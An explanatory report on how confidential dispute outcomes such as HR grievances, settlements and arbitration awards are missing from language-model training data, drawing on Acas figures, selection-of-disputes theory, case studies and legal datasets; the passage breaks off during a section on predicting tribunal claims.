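# Confidential dispute decisions as missing AI training data, and the effect on model values

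## Which disputes are decided in private, and how much reaches the public?

Most legal and workplace disputes end without a public ruling. The parties settle, a private arbitrator decides, or an employer's human resources (HR) department rules on a complaint and files the outcome. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from text that rarely includes records of these outcomes. Instead, they learn from a public proxy for these private decisions: court judgments, a small number of arbitration awards, official guidance, and arguments that people post online.

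A private dispute domain is any area in which most disputes end in decisions or agreements that outsiders cannot read. A model may pick up standards of fairness, fault and remedy that suit public cases but fit private ones badly. This is a hypothesis, and no known experiment has traced a model's values to missing private decisions. The share of disputes that stays private is easier to estimate, at least for employment disputes in Great Britain, where a public body counts them at several stages.

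### One complaint and its possible endings

Suppose a warehouse worker complains that her supervisor cut her shifts after she objected to his remarks about her. She would normally start with her employer's grievance procedure. Someone in management or HR interviews the people involved, decides whether the complaint holds up, and writes to her with the outcome. The employer keeps the file. In Great Britain it has some incentive to keep a decent one, because an employment tribunal can raise or cut an award by up to 25% if either side unreasonably failed to follow the official code on grievances and discipline, according to the Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service (Acas, 2026). The outcome letter will usually contain reasons, though perhaps only a paragraph of them. Outsiders don't see such letters mainly because nobody publishes them, though data protection law also limits what the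 employer could release about named people.

If the grievance fails, a mediator may try to help the two sides agree. The mediator has no power to decide the dispute, so there is no ruling or reasons, only the agreement, if they reach one, and any notes the mediator keeps. Acas conciliation works in much the same way. Secrecy has a firmer basis here than in a grievance, because mediators normally ask both sides to sign a promise of confidentiality, and in Britain a statute forbids Acas, with listed exceptions, to disclose information about the workers and employers it deals with.

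The dispute may end, with or without a mediator, in a settlement, an agreement that closes it without a ruling. Typically the employer pays a sum, the worker drops the claim, and one or both promise not to discuss it. The secrecy comes from the contract, and only the parties and their lawyers hold copies. A settlement records the terms but not the reasoning behind them. A payment of £8,000 might reflect a strong claim, or a weak one that would have cost more to defend, and the document need not show which.

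An arbitration award is the private document that looks most like a court judgment. It is the binding decision of an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the parties have agreed to use instead of a court, often through a clause in an employment contract that the worker signed long before any dispute. The practice is common in the United States, while in Britain individual employment claims mostly go to public tribunals. Under the American Arbitration Association's *Employment Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures* (2026), the award must give written reasons unless all the parties agree otherwise, and the arbitrator can grant any remedy a court could have granted. The association, a non-profit body that administers arbitrations, may publish an award with the names of parties and witnesses removed, but does not have to. If the parties settle and ask the arbitrator to write their terms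 into a "consent award", that award stays out of public view unless they agree to release it.

"Private", "confidential" and "unpublished" mean different things, and the differences matter for training data. A proceeding is private when outsiders cannot attend. A record is confidential when somebody has a duty not to disclose it. It is unpublished when no one has put it where outsiders would find it, whether or not any duty applies. Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, for example, hearings are private, and the association and the arbitrator must keep the case confidential. But the worker and the employer may talk about the case unless a contract, a law or an order from the arbitrator stops them.

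A developer who wants to use an unpublished grievance letter might need only the employer's cooperation, careful redaction and money. To use a confidential settlement, the developer needs the consent of the people who promised silence, or a change in the law. Some of what happened in private hearings cannot be recovered under any rule, because these hearings are transcribed only if someone arranges it.

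### How a model comes to judge a dispute

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to better predict each next word or piece of a word. It tends to retain any regularity that helps with prediction, including regularities in how writers assign blame. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In a further stage, people compare answers and mark the better one, or another model compares them against a written list of principles. Training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

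Alignment is the work of getting a system to behave as people intend. It can fail through value misgeneralization, in which a model learns a standard of judgment that fits its training examples but departs from the intended standard in cases those examples left out. Suppose developers want a model to recommend whatever is fair to both people in a dispute, given their situation, but in nearly every dispute in the training text the job had already ended and the remedy was money. The model could match all those examples by learning a narrower standard, such as "find who broke the rule and price the breach". The two standards would lead to different recommendations for the warehouse worker, who still has her job and may want her shifts back and a different supervisor. Preference training could correct the error if the people or principles used to judge the model's answers cover cases like hers.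 This example illustrates the mechanism and is not a finding about any existing model.

Some material about private dispute resolution does reach AI models. In Britain, Acas has structured its online advice so that AI tools can find, summarise and reference it, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). A model can therefore learn from these pages, in some detail, how Acas recommends handling a grievance, but not what employers decided when they followed the advice or what workers accepted.

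### The British funnel

A worker who wants to bring a claim to an employment tribunal must usually notify Acas first. Acas then offers early conciliation, an attempt to reach agreement before a claim is filed. If that fails, the worker can file a claim, and Acas tries again before the hearing. From April 2025 to March 2026, Acas handled over 150,000 notifications, after a 27% rise in volume. Its headline percentages have different denominators, so they can't be read as successive stages of one process. The table shows them with a further figure from Acas' quarterly bulletin, *Early conciliation and employment tribunal data for England, Scotland, and Wales*.

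| Figure | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | Notifications that end in a conciliated settlement "or another positive outcome" | Early conciliation notifications |
| 64–68% | Notifications that had not led to a tribunal claim when Acas published | Worker-led notifications received in a quarter (July to December 2025) |
| 80% | Claims that Acas counts as positively resolved after conciliation | Employment tribunal cases |
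| 7% | Disputes that reach a hearing | Tribunal cases closed in the year "that touched Acas", or notifications: the annual report gives both |

The tempting calculation takes the 64% of notifications that conciliation did not resolve, multiplies by the 20% of tribunal cases that went unresolved, and concludes that about 13% of disputes reach a hearing. That is nearly double Acas's own figure. The mistake is to assume that everyone whom conciliation failed went on to claim. Many did not. Of roughly 36,000 worker-led notifications in the last quarter of 2025, Acas records 3,624 as settled through its conciliators, about one in ten. Yet 68% had produced no claim. More than half of all notifications, then, ended with neither a recorded Acas settlement nor a tribunal claim. Some of these workers presumably got what they wanted directly from the employer, and others found a new job or gave up.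 The bulletin does not break them down. (A few may also have claimed later, after publication.)

The same arithmetic helps show what the 7% is a share of. In his introduction to the annual report, the Acas chief executive gives it as a share of closed tribunal cases that involved the service. The report's review of the strategy that ended in 2025 gives it as a share of early conciliation notifications. If about a fifth of tribunal claims go to a hearing, 7% cannot be a share of tribunal claims alone. But if 32% to 36% of notifications lead to a claim, and 20% or 21% of claims lead to a hearing, then 6% to 8% of notifications lead to a hearing. So notifications are very probably the right denominator. This is only a check on plausibility, because the claims that closed in a given quarter began as notifications many months earlier.

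Counting hearings directly gives an even lower figure, less than 4% of the year's notifications. Over the four quarters, Acas lists about 20,800 tribunal claims as settled or withdrawn, and its percentages imply that about 5,400 others went to a hearing. The difference between the two estimates is at least partly due to a growing backlog, since about 40,500 claims came in during the year and only about 26,000 closed. On these figures, between one in 28 and one in 14 notifications leads to the kind of hearing that can produce a reasoned public judgment, the material that researchers have gathered into datasets.

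The mix of disputes that reach a hearing also differs from the mix of all disputes. Acas sorts cases into tracks by legal complexity. In January to March 2026, 63% of closed "fast track" claims, mostly about unpaid wages and similar matters, ended without a hearing. For "open track" claims, which involve discrimination or whistleblowing, the share was 85%. A wage claim that had reached the tribunal was thus more than twice as likely to go to a hearing as a discrimination claim. The earlier stage has the opposite effect, because workers with simple money disputes are less likely to file a claim: 79% of fast track notifications in the previous quarter had led to no claim, against 64% on the open track. A systematic difference between the cases one can observe and all cases is called a selection effect. These figures show one for type of dispute, but not whether the stronger or the weaker claims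 within a type reach a hearing.

### Complaints that never leave the workplace

Most conflict at work never reaches Acas, where the funnel starts. No one keeps a register of internal grievances, so the evidence comes from surveys. For *How do UK workers experience, respond to, and resolve conflict*, Mezzanzanica, Pantelidou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,558 people of working age on behalf of Acas in August and September 2025. They found that 44% had experienced conflict at work in the previous twelve months, on a broad definition that includes a difficult relationship with a colleague or a disagreement with a customer.

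Acas reports what the 1,943 people in conflict did about it, and they could name more than one action. About 45% talked to their manager, 30% talked informally to the other person, and 19% did nothing. Only 9% used a formal grievance or complaint, 6% mentioned a formal capability, absence or disciplinary process, and 2% contacted Acas. Fewer than one in two hundred, or fewer than ten people, filed a tribunal claim. Half of those in conflict considered the matter fully or largely resolved.

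These shares give only rough national totals. Nine per cent of 44% is about 4% of workers, which in a labour market of some 34 million people would be well over a million formal grievances or complaints a year. Acas still cites a 2021 report's much lower estimate of 374,760 formal grievances a year, along with 1.7 million formal disciplinary cases. Part of the difference may be because the survey question covers "complaints" as well as grievances and lets workers decide what counts as formal. Even with the lower estimate, grievances and disciplinary cases together come to about two million formal internal processes a year, compared with roughly 5,400 tribunal hearings.

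Grievance outcomes may matter more than settlements for a model's training data. Most settlements are bargains, whereas a grievance outcome is a judgment by someone who heard both sides, decided what happened and chose a response. Employers can also choose some responses that a tribunal seldom or never orders, such as a new reporting line or an apology. Of these private outcomes, grievance outcomes have the weakest legal barrier around much of their content and leave the least public trace.

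### Arbitration and the federal courts in the United States

Most of the cases in large American arbitration totals are irrelevant here. The American Arbitration Association's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists more than 580,000 new cases for the year, but over 511,000 of these were no-fault insurance submissions in New York. There were 4,439 single employment cases and 9,419 single consumer cases. JAMS, another large provider, received 21,939 new cases of all kinds.

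Most arbitration cases also end in settlement. In 77% of the employment cases that the American Arbitration Association closed in 2025, the parties settled before an award. According to the association's *Mass Arbitration in Transition*, arbitrators decided about 9% of individual employment cases by award. If closures roughly keep pace with filings, one of the country's main providers produces roughly 400 reasoned employment decisions a year. The totals fluctuate widely because of mass arbitrations, in which a law firm files at least 25 similar demands against one company. In 2025 the association moved 33,008 mass employment cases to the merits stage, nearly all of them from one filing the year before. Only 1,393 mass employment cases at that stage closed during the year, about 7% of them by award.

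British and American settlement rates are similar, but the two systems differ in what they make public about cases that don't settle. A British worker who refuses every offer and goes to a hearing gets a public judgment. If an American worker bound by an arbitration clause does the same, the arbitration provider may or may not publish the award, although some states require providers to release basic data about their cases.

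Even disputes that go to a public court are less visible than one might expect. In *Mapping the Iceberg*, Boyd, Kim and Schlanger (2020) measured this for US federal district courts, the federal trial courts. They used a supplemented set of litigation data from a project on the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination. They compared three views of the courts' work. The narrowest contained only opinions that the courts had formally published. The second added the "unpublished" opinions available on Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial research services. "Unpublished" is a formal label here, and anyone with a subscription can read many such opinions. The widest view came from PACER, the courts' electronic record system, which holds each case's docket sheet, a running list of everything filed and ordered.

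Boyd and colleagues found that which cases and motions were visible varied greatly by source. The choice of source could also change a study's conclusions, for instance about how often litigants succeed, or whether judges behave differently depending on the party of the president who appointed them. This is the closest available measurement of the problem with training a language model on whichever opinions are easy to obtain. However, the finding concerns researchers' statistics, so applying it to what a model learns is an inference.

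Legal databases also lack many appeals court decisions. *Missing Decisions* (2021) reports that in most federal circuits, at least a quarter of the appeals that the courts count as decided on the merits do not appear in Westlaw or Lexis. It also found similar gaps in Bloomberg Law. Many scholars had assumed that the databases were nearly complete.

Coverage has improved since, at least for dockets. LawSites' *With Latest Additions, Lex Machina's Legal Analytics Now Cover Every Federal District* (2024) reports that the analytics company Lex Machina added 500,000 cases and now covers virtually every federal district civil case except prisoner petitions. Technical effort and money can evidently close much of the gap where records are merely hard to collect, but they do less for settlements. The docket of a settled case usually shows a complaint, some motions and a dismissal, while the terms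 stay with the parties. There are rare exceptions, such as New York, where lawyers in many injury cases must report settlement amounts to the court system.

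## Are public disputes different from private ones?

In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes, because parties settle some kinds of case more readily than others. Nearly everyone who studies litigation now accepts this. A model trained on public rulings would therefore have examples that are atypical as well as fewer in number. Predicting what the model would learn from them requires knowing how tried cases differ from settled ones, and researchers still disagree about that.

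### A line, a standard and two guesses

Priest and Klein's model places every dispute on a line according to how bad the defendant's conduct was, with worse conduct further to the right. A dispute's position is y, and the legal boundary is the decision standard, y∗. The plaintiff wins at trial if y is at or above y∗, and otherwise the defendant wins. *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) gives the example of a road accident, where y might be the defendant's speed and y∗ the speed limit.

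Both parties know the speed limit, but neither knows the car's true speed, y. The plaintiff saw the car coming, and the defendant remembers glancing at the speedometer. The plaintiff's estimate is y_p = y + ε_p, and the defendant's is y_d = y + ε_d. The errors are independent and follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, σ, which measures their typical size. Because each party knows its estimate could be off, it works out the probability that the plaintiff will win. The plaintiff's figure for this probability is P_p, and the defendant's is P_d.

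Then the money comes in. Let J be the damages a court would award, C_p and C_d what a trial would cost each side, and S_p and S_d what a settlement would cost each side to arrange. The plaintiff will accept nothing below P_p J − C_p + S_p, and the defendant will pay nothing above P_d J + C_d − S_d. If the plaintiff's minimum is higher than the defendant's maximum, no settlement can satisfy both. With C for the two trial costs together and S for the two settlement costs together, the condition for a trial becomes:

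P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

In this model, the parties go to trial when the plaintiff puts the chance of a plaintiff win higher than the defendant does, and the gap is larger than the savings from settling as a share of the sum at stake. The model also assumes that parties always settle when they could agree on a figure, which is much less obvious.

*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) uses an example to show why the same disagreement about the facts matters more in close cases. Suppose the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the standard, so she gives herself a 50% chance of winning. The defendant's estimate is one standard deviation lower, so he gives her 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, the plaintiff would give herself 2.2% and the defendant would give her 0.1%, a gap of about 2 points. They would still disagree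 about the facts by as much as before, but both would expect her to lose.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the warehouse worker's claim is worth £30,000 and a trial would cost each side £3,500 more than settling. The two sides go to trial if their estimates of her chance of winning differ by more than £7,000 divided by £30,000, or about 23 points. With the 34-point gap, she won't take less than £11,500 and her employer won't pay more than about £8,300, so they go to trial. If the facts are overwhelmingly on her side, the same error in the estimates might leave her 99.9% sure of winning and her employer 97.7% sure that she will. She would then take anything above roughly £26,500, and her employer would pay nearly £33,000. They settle for close to the full value of the claim, so no judge describes what the employer did.

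Hopeless claims disappear too, though the model's explanation for this is less convincing. It assumes the plaintiff extracts a small settlement by threatening a trial she would be foolish to pursue, an assumption that Klerman and colleagues replace in their own version. In practice, many such plaintiffs presumably give up. Either way, if the model is right, a collection of judgments contains many disputes near the legal boundary and few flagrant wrongs or baseless complaints.

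The model's most famous prediction, that plaintiffs should win about 50% of trials whatever the law says, is its least useful one here. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, only cases very close to the standard go to trial, and about half of those fall on each side of it. The result is mathematically correct if both sides have equal amounts at stake, but only in the limit where almost nothing goes to trial. Priest and Klein believed the United States was near that limit because about 1% of cases there reached trial. But judges dispose of many cases on motions without a trial, and Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds. In other countries the settlement rate is often 20% or lower.

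Priest and Klein also thought selection was so strong that nobody could infer anything about the law or the quality of claims from how often plaintiffs win. Klerman and Lee know of only one direct test, which concerns employment. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue reasoned in 1995 that workers who lose their jobs in a recession, with little prospect of a new one, will sue on weaker grounds. If selection were complete, the success rate at trial would stay the same in recessions, but it fell. Tried cases therefore carry some information about the disputes behind them, though they give a distorted picture.

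### When one side knows more

In Priest and Klein's model, the two parties are equally badly informed. Economists developed a second family of models at about the same time, in which one party knows the true chance of winning and the other knows only how cases generally turn out. These models produce a quite different selection of cases.

Suppose a hundred workers each bring a £30,000 claim, and going to trial would cost each side a further £3,500. In half of the cases the employer's own emails give the worker an 80% chance of winning, and in the other half the chance is 20%. The employers know which kind of case they have, but the workers don't. Each worker makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. An employer with bad emails will pay up to £27,500 to avoid trial, and one with clean emails will pay up to £9,500. A worker who demands £9,500 is sure to get it. A worker who demands £27,500 gets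 it half the time and otherwise goes to a trial worth £2,500 to her after costs. She asks for the larger sum because it brings her £15,000 on average.

All fifty strong claims settle and all fifty weak ones go to trial, where workers win about ten. If every case had gone to trial, workers would have won half. The trials come from the end of the range that favours the side with inside information, rather than clustering around the legal standard, and they can include cases that were never close. If the workers had that information instead, the trials would skew in their favour. The law professor Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that a model of this kind can produce any rate of plaintiff victory.

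Real workplace disputes probably lie between the two families. Klerman and colleagues give the example of a dismissed employee who sues for discrimination. She knows more about how her supervisor treated her, and the employer knows more about how her work compared with her colleagues', but each can find out some of what the other knows. In their model of this overlapping knowledge, close cases again tend to go to trial, but the win rate favours whichever side makes the take-it-or-leave-it offer, because that side can settle nearly all the cases it expects to lose. One party can then win most trials even though the evidence in each favours it only slightly, so a long run of employer victories is weak evidence that the workers' complaints were bad.

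Court records alone can't easily show which model is right. Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, tested the models on about half a million observations from Taiwan, where fewer than a quarter of cases settle. Their results tend to support Priest and Klein, including the prediction that win rates move towards 50% as trials become rarer, and give less support to models in which only one side is informed. They call the evidence strongly suggestive rather than conclusive, partly because of an objection from another legal scholar, Jonah Gelbach. He points out that court data don't show quantities such as the parties' private stakes, and that with suitable values for these, a generalised Priest-Klein model can fit almost any combination of settlement rates and win rates. Chang and Hubbard respond sensibly by fixing their assumptions in advance, but this leaves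 the assumptions untested, and it would be much better to look at the settled cases.

### Judging the cases that settled

Researchers rarely get to compare public disputes with private ones. The clearest modern example comes from medical malpractice, where insurers keep a file on every claim however it ends. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006), physicians read 1,452 closed files from five American insurers and judged whether a medical error had harmed the patient. They found an error in 889 claims, and an injury without an error in 515. Of the claims that involved no error, 23% went to trial, compared with 10% of those that did.

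On those percentages, claims without error made up 37% of the injury claims in the sample but somewhere around 57% of the ones that reached trial. The outcomes differed as well:

| | Claims with error | Claims without error |
|---|---|---|
| Went to trial | 10% | 23% |
| Patient received payment, if resolved out of court | 77% | 34% |
| Patient received payment, if decided by verdict | 43% | 9% |

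In the public verdicts, patients lost more often than not even when a physician reviewing the file thought there had been an error. In the private files, most such patients were paid. Studdert and Mello (2007), in *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"*, analysed the same claims further and found that a trial verdict was the strongest predictor that a claim with merit would go unpaid. They take this to suggest that injured patients fare poorly before juries. Another possibility is that the error claims that reached trial were the ones where error was hardest to prove. A model trained on the verdicts would learn the effects of both jury decisions and case selection without distinguishing them.

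The study could exaggerate the contrast because the physicians could see how each claim had ended. Removing that information from the files was impractical, so they were told to ignore it. If some of them still treated a large payment as a sign of error, or a verdict for the doctor as a sign of no error, the gap between 10% and 23% would be too wide. Second reviewers, who read a tenth of the files without seeing the first review, agreed with it about error reasonably well but far from perfectly. The physicians were also judging medical error, which is not the same as legal negligence.

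Court records from thirteenth-century England avoid part of this problem, because the same kind of jurors judged both the settled cases and the others. Victims or their relatives prosecuted much crime themselves, and they often dropped the case in return for payment. Klerman's *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* (2012) covers prosecutions from 1239 to 1263. Judges had recently stopped honouring these settlements and had begun sending settled defendants to a jury anyway. A trial could go ahead without the prosecutor because jurors were local men who were expected to know the facts already.

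In one Bedfordshire case, John son of Benedict told the judges that he no longer wanted to prosecute Ivo Quarel and two others. The jurors reported that the parties had settled. They also reported that Quarel had struck John in the head with a hatchet, and that Quarel's party had carried John off by boat, dragged him through a window of Quarel's house and planted a blanket and some linen on him to make him look like a thief. Quarel had to promise the king forty marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money. Under the older practice, the settlement would in effect have acquitted Quarel.

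Juries found the defendant guilty as charged in 82% of the 60 settled cases with a recorded verdict and in 37% of the 123 litigated ones. Klerman's later accounts of the study conflict. His 2025 essay with Lee gives 82% for litigated cases and 37% for settled ones, whereas a 2017 draft with two co-authors describes strong cases as more likely to settle. The original study's separate figures for two shorter periods show that the essay reversed the labels. Among settled cases, the share found guilty as charged was 87% in the first period and 73% in the second, compared with 44% and 31% among litigated cases.

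Jurors could also return a mixed verdict, such as guilty of battery where the charge was maiming. They did so in 30% of litigated cases but only 8% of settled ones. In the 57 cases that prosecutors abandoned, 74% of defendants were innocent. This pattern is close to what Priest and Klein would predict. Clearly guilty defendants tended to settle, prosecutors tended to drop cases against clearly innocent ones, and a disproportionate share of the mixed cases went to trial.

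Missing records are the main threat to the result. Of 128 cases known to have settled, 68 have no surviving verdict. If all those defendants had been innocent, the share guilty as charged would fall to 38%, almost the same as at trial. Klerman thinks this is unlikely because clerks reliably recorded innocent verdicts in the abandoned cases. Jurors might also have treated a settlement as a confession. Klerman answers that they would have had reason to do so only if guilty defendants did settle more often, and that this would not explain why mixed verdicts were so common at trial.

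Both studies found that stronger claims settled more often. Unequal stakes may explain this, because in Priest and Klein's model a party with more at stake settles all but its safest cases. In both settings, the defendant probably had more to lose than the accuser stood to gain. A doctor risks a reputation, and a convicted medieval defendant paid a fine to the king, not to the victim. But doctors and medieval defendants probably also knew more about what had happened, and models in which one side knows more predict the same pattern. The studies are therefore good evidence that selection occurs, and of its direction in these two fields, but they don't identify the cause. That makes it risky to assume the same direction in a field where the stakes or the information are divided differently between the parties.

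### What New York's confidential files show

Since 1957, lawyers in Manhattan and the Bronx who work for a share of the client's winnings have had to file a "closing statement" with the court. It records how the case ended, how much the defendant paid and how lawyer and client divided the money. The requirement is meant to stop lawyers overcharging, and the statements are confidential unless the presiding justice of the appellate court orders otherwise. In 2014 a group of researchers obtained such an order, with severe restrictions to protect the people named. Court administrators then gave them scanned forms for 2004 to 2013 and a partial database.

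*Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) describes a collection of 292,689 cases, mostly injury claims. Of these, 84.2% settled, 13.2% ended when the client abandoned the claim, and 1.3% ended in a judgment. The outcome of the remaining 1.3% is unknown. About 45% of all the cases ended before anyone filed a lawsuit, so even a complete archive of court dockets would not include them.

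| Type of case | Number of cases | Mean recovery | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 246,540 | $89,168 | $4,796 | $12,000 | $37,500 | $125,000 | $1,305,681 |
| Adjudicated | 3,849 | $92,534 | $0 | $0 | $6,000 | $78,845 | $2,010,000 |
| Adjudicated, plaintiff recovered something | 1,130 | $315,187 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $148,153 | $659,772 | $5,000,000 |

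In these New York cases, the median plaintiff who settled received $12,000, while the median plaintiff who went to judgment received nothing, because defendants won 71% of those cases. The averages for the two groups hide this difference. They are within 4% of each other, but only because the minority who won at trial received $315,187 on average. A system trained to predict the remedy from judgments alone would learn from mostly zeros and an occasional very large award. In the private settlements, which are the majority, nearly everyone gets something and few people get much. The difference in payouts was measured, but its effect on a language model is an inference.

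Part of the difference comes from how trials and settlements resolve claims, rather than from which cases go to trial. A court deciding liability must usually pick a winner, whereas the parties can settle a claim with a 29% chance of winning for 29% of the damages. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) allows for this by comparing settlements with expected judgments, which are the damages awarded multiplied by the overall chance of winning. The two distributions looked remarkably alike, and the paper suggests that selection bias in these cases might be small or absent.

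They also built a model to show how that could happen. The model assumes that both sides agree on the plaintiff's chance of winning but misjudge the damages, with percentage errors no bigger for large claims than for small ones. It also assumes that trial costs rise in proportion to the claim. Whether the parties settle then depends only on the errors, so a claim for $10,000 is just as likely to reach trial as one for $1 million. When nearly all cases settle, the average settlement is also close to the average judgment. In a comment published under the same title, Schweizer (2018) reached similar results by assuming instead that each party receives private information.

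The no-selection reading warrants caution for several reasons, most of which appear in the article's 2017 draft. The comparison assumes that plaintiffs win 29% of the time at every level of damages. Nobody can check this, because a court that finds for the defendant never says what the claim was worth. Statistical tests reject the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same, a result Helland and colleagues attribute mainly to settlements bunching at round figures such as $25,000. A few very large payments also strongly influence the averages, and the analysis leaves out the abandoned cases, about one in eight.

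More importantly, other explanations fit the data just as well. High-value cases may settle more often, which would raise the average settlement, while defendants bargain harder, which would lower it. Or defendants may know more in some cases and plaintiffs in others, so that the two skews cancel out. Helland and colleagues show that generalised versions of all the standard models can reproduce their data, and they prefer the no-selection model mainly because it needs the fewest assumptions. In a 2025 review, two of the three researchers, Klerman and Lee, call the finding unusual and conclude that nearly all the evidence suggests some selection. They compare the finding with Leandra Lederman's study of the US Tax Court, which found that cases with more money at stake were more likely to go to trial.

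The New York result conflicts less with the malpractice and medieval studies than it first appears. Those studies measured merit, based on someone's judgment of whether the defendant was at fault. The New York closing statements contain only amounts, and a $12,000 settlement could reflect a strong claim for a minor injury or a weak claim for a serious one. Tried and settled cases could therefore have similar average values and still differ sharply in how often the defendant was at fault. For a model that is supposed to learn about fault as well as money, the New York data are informative only about money. The lack of data on fault also limits any statistical correction for selection, which needs some information about the missing cases.

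### From trials to arbitration and HR decisions

Tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, which is among the best-established findings in the study of litigation. The direction and size of the skew are not well established, and they seem to vary by field. Plaintiffs won 21% of the malpractice verdicts and 29% of the New York judgments, but about 80% of Japanese court decisions over fatal car accidents in a study that Chang and Hubbard cite. The Acas figures don't show the direction of the skew for British employment disputes, because they sort claims by type and not by strength.

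Much of the theory also applies to arbitration, because the parties there bargain under the threat of a binding decision. The inequality still holds with an award in place of a judgment, and selection could be strong because most employment arbitrations settle before an award. Its strength and direction could differ from those in court, though. An employer that fears publicity has a reason to settle its worst cases before a public trial, but a weaker reason if the hearing is private and the award may never be published. But large employers are often repeat players, parties that take part in many similar disputes, usually against one-time opponents, so they may know more than the worker about how arbitrators tend to rule. These are inferences from the models, since the studies above measured court cases and insurance claims. The awards that become public have also been selected a second time,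 by whoever decided which ones to publish.

Priest and Klein's theory fits internal HR decisions badly. A worker who files a grievance is usually not choosing between a settlement and a trial, and often no sum of money is at stake that could stand in for the judgment, J. A manager decides the complaint whether it is strong or weak. Most of the selection happens earlier, when people choose whether to complain formally. Few people in the Acas survey did, and the model does not predict which ones.

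Private and public decisions may also apply different standards. Employers can act on conduct that breaks their own rules without breaking the law, so y∗ for a grievance can lie well to the left of y∗ for a tribunal. Suppose the supervisor's remarks to the warehouse worker were demeaning but fell short of unlawful harassment. HR could uphold her complaint and move him to another team, while a tribunal could dismiss her claim on the same facts, and both decisions would be correct by their own standards. A model trained on even a random sample of tribunal judgments would therefore learn only the tribunal's standard.

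## What do models learn from published judgments and awards?

A judge writes a judgment after deciding who has won, and selects the facts that explain the decision. Published judgments therefore describe disputes in a form that the parties didn't have at the time, in addition to coming from an unusual set of disputes. Researchers have measured how much this hindsight helps a computer predict results. Some of the best evidence comes from British employment tribunals, which would hear the warehouse worker's claim if it didn't settle.

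### What open legal datasets contain

The companies behind the leading chatbots publish little about their training text, so open collections are the best guide to the legal material available. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) gathers about 256 gigabytes of legal and administrative text from 35 public sources, mostly American. It includes court opinions, statutes, contracts, casebooks and the decisions of agencies such as the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions. It also has court filings from 2018 onwards, including briefs, in which each side argues its case, and some exhibits. These filings are valuable because lawyers wrote many of them before anyone knew the result. But dockets generally leave out evidence that neither side referred to, and the collection lists no commercial arbitration awards or employers' decisions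 on grievances among its case material.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer and far larger collection, with eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. Its case law comes from the Caselaw Access Project, with 40 million pages of American decisions spanning 365 years, and from CourtListener, with 900,000 cases from 479 courts. The researchers trained two small language models on the collection that performed about as well as older models of similar size trained on unlicensed text. A developer could therefore build a working model from such sources alone, and everything it learned from case law would come from disputes that reached a court. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) also offers ready-made exercises for later stages of training, drawn from the public record, including questions and answers about federal regulations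 and prediction tasks built from case dockets.

British judgments are easy to read one at a time but harder to collect in bulk. Henderson and colleagues left out the main free archive of British and Irish judgments because its terms forbid storing copies. *The Cambridge Law Corpus* (Östling, Sargeant and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 258,146 cases from 53 courts, available only to researchers with ethical clearance at universities and similar institutions.

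For *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), Xie, Steffek and colleagues prepared the employment tribunal part of that corpus for research on prediction. They started with 52,339 cases and dropped every single-page decision, which left 19,090. Many of the short decisions record that a worker withdrew the claim, or that the employer never responded and lost by default. Dropping them makes sense in a study that needs facts and reasons. But a withdrawal can be the only public trace of a settlement, so this step probably removed many of the cases that had ended by agreement.

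### Facts chosen after the result

Before a tribunal gives judgment, the worker fills in a claim form, the employer answers on a response form, and the two sides exchange evidence and perhaps offers. Researchers can rarely obtain any of this writing, so they usually have only the judge's account.

If the tribunal believes the supervisor and the warehouse worker loses, the judgment may present his version as fact and mention hers only in a sentence about evidence the tribunal did not accept. If the tribunal had believed her, the same evidence could have produced a very different statement of facts. Sargeant and Magnusson, in *Bias in Legal Data for Generative AI* (2024), survey the types of bias in case law and their sources. Xie and colleagues cite their work and warn that a judge who already knows the result may reveal it in their wording, and that both models and human experts could pick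 up the hints.

A single judgment may not cover the whole dispute either. Tribunals can rule on liability, remedy and costs at separate hearings and issue a document for each. A worker may win a preliminary ruling that she counts as disabled and later lose her discrimination claim. A model trained on only one of these documents could learn that an employer was at fault but not what remedy the tribunal ordered.

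Hindsight of this kind encourages shortcut learning, in which a model scores well by using cues that happen to accompany the right answer instead of the reasons it is right. *Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found this in Legal-BERT, a language model trained on legal text. The words that most influenced its predictions were mainly punctuation marks and function words, which are grammatical words that don't describe what anyone did. A trivial change to the text could reverse a prediction. Ordinary testing tends to miss the problem because the test cases usually come from the same courts as the training cases and so contain the same cues.

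### Predicting 33,158 tribunal claims

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much the text of tribunal judgments reveals about their outcomes. They divided 13,253 judgments from the Cambridge data into 33,158 claims, because a tribunal may uphold a worker's claim for unpaid wages but reject her claim of discrimination. For each claim, the models received a description of a few words, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts in about 80 words. GPT-4 had extracted this summary from the judgment, with instructions to leave out the result.

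The task was to label each claim a win, a loss or "other", which covered interim rulings such as an order for more evidence. A language model labelled the 32,030 training claims, and a human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims by reading the full judgments.

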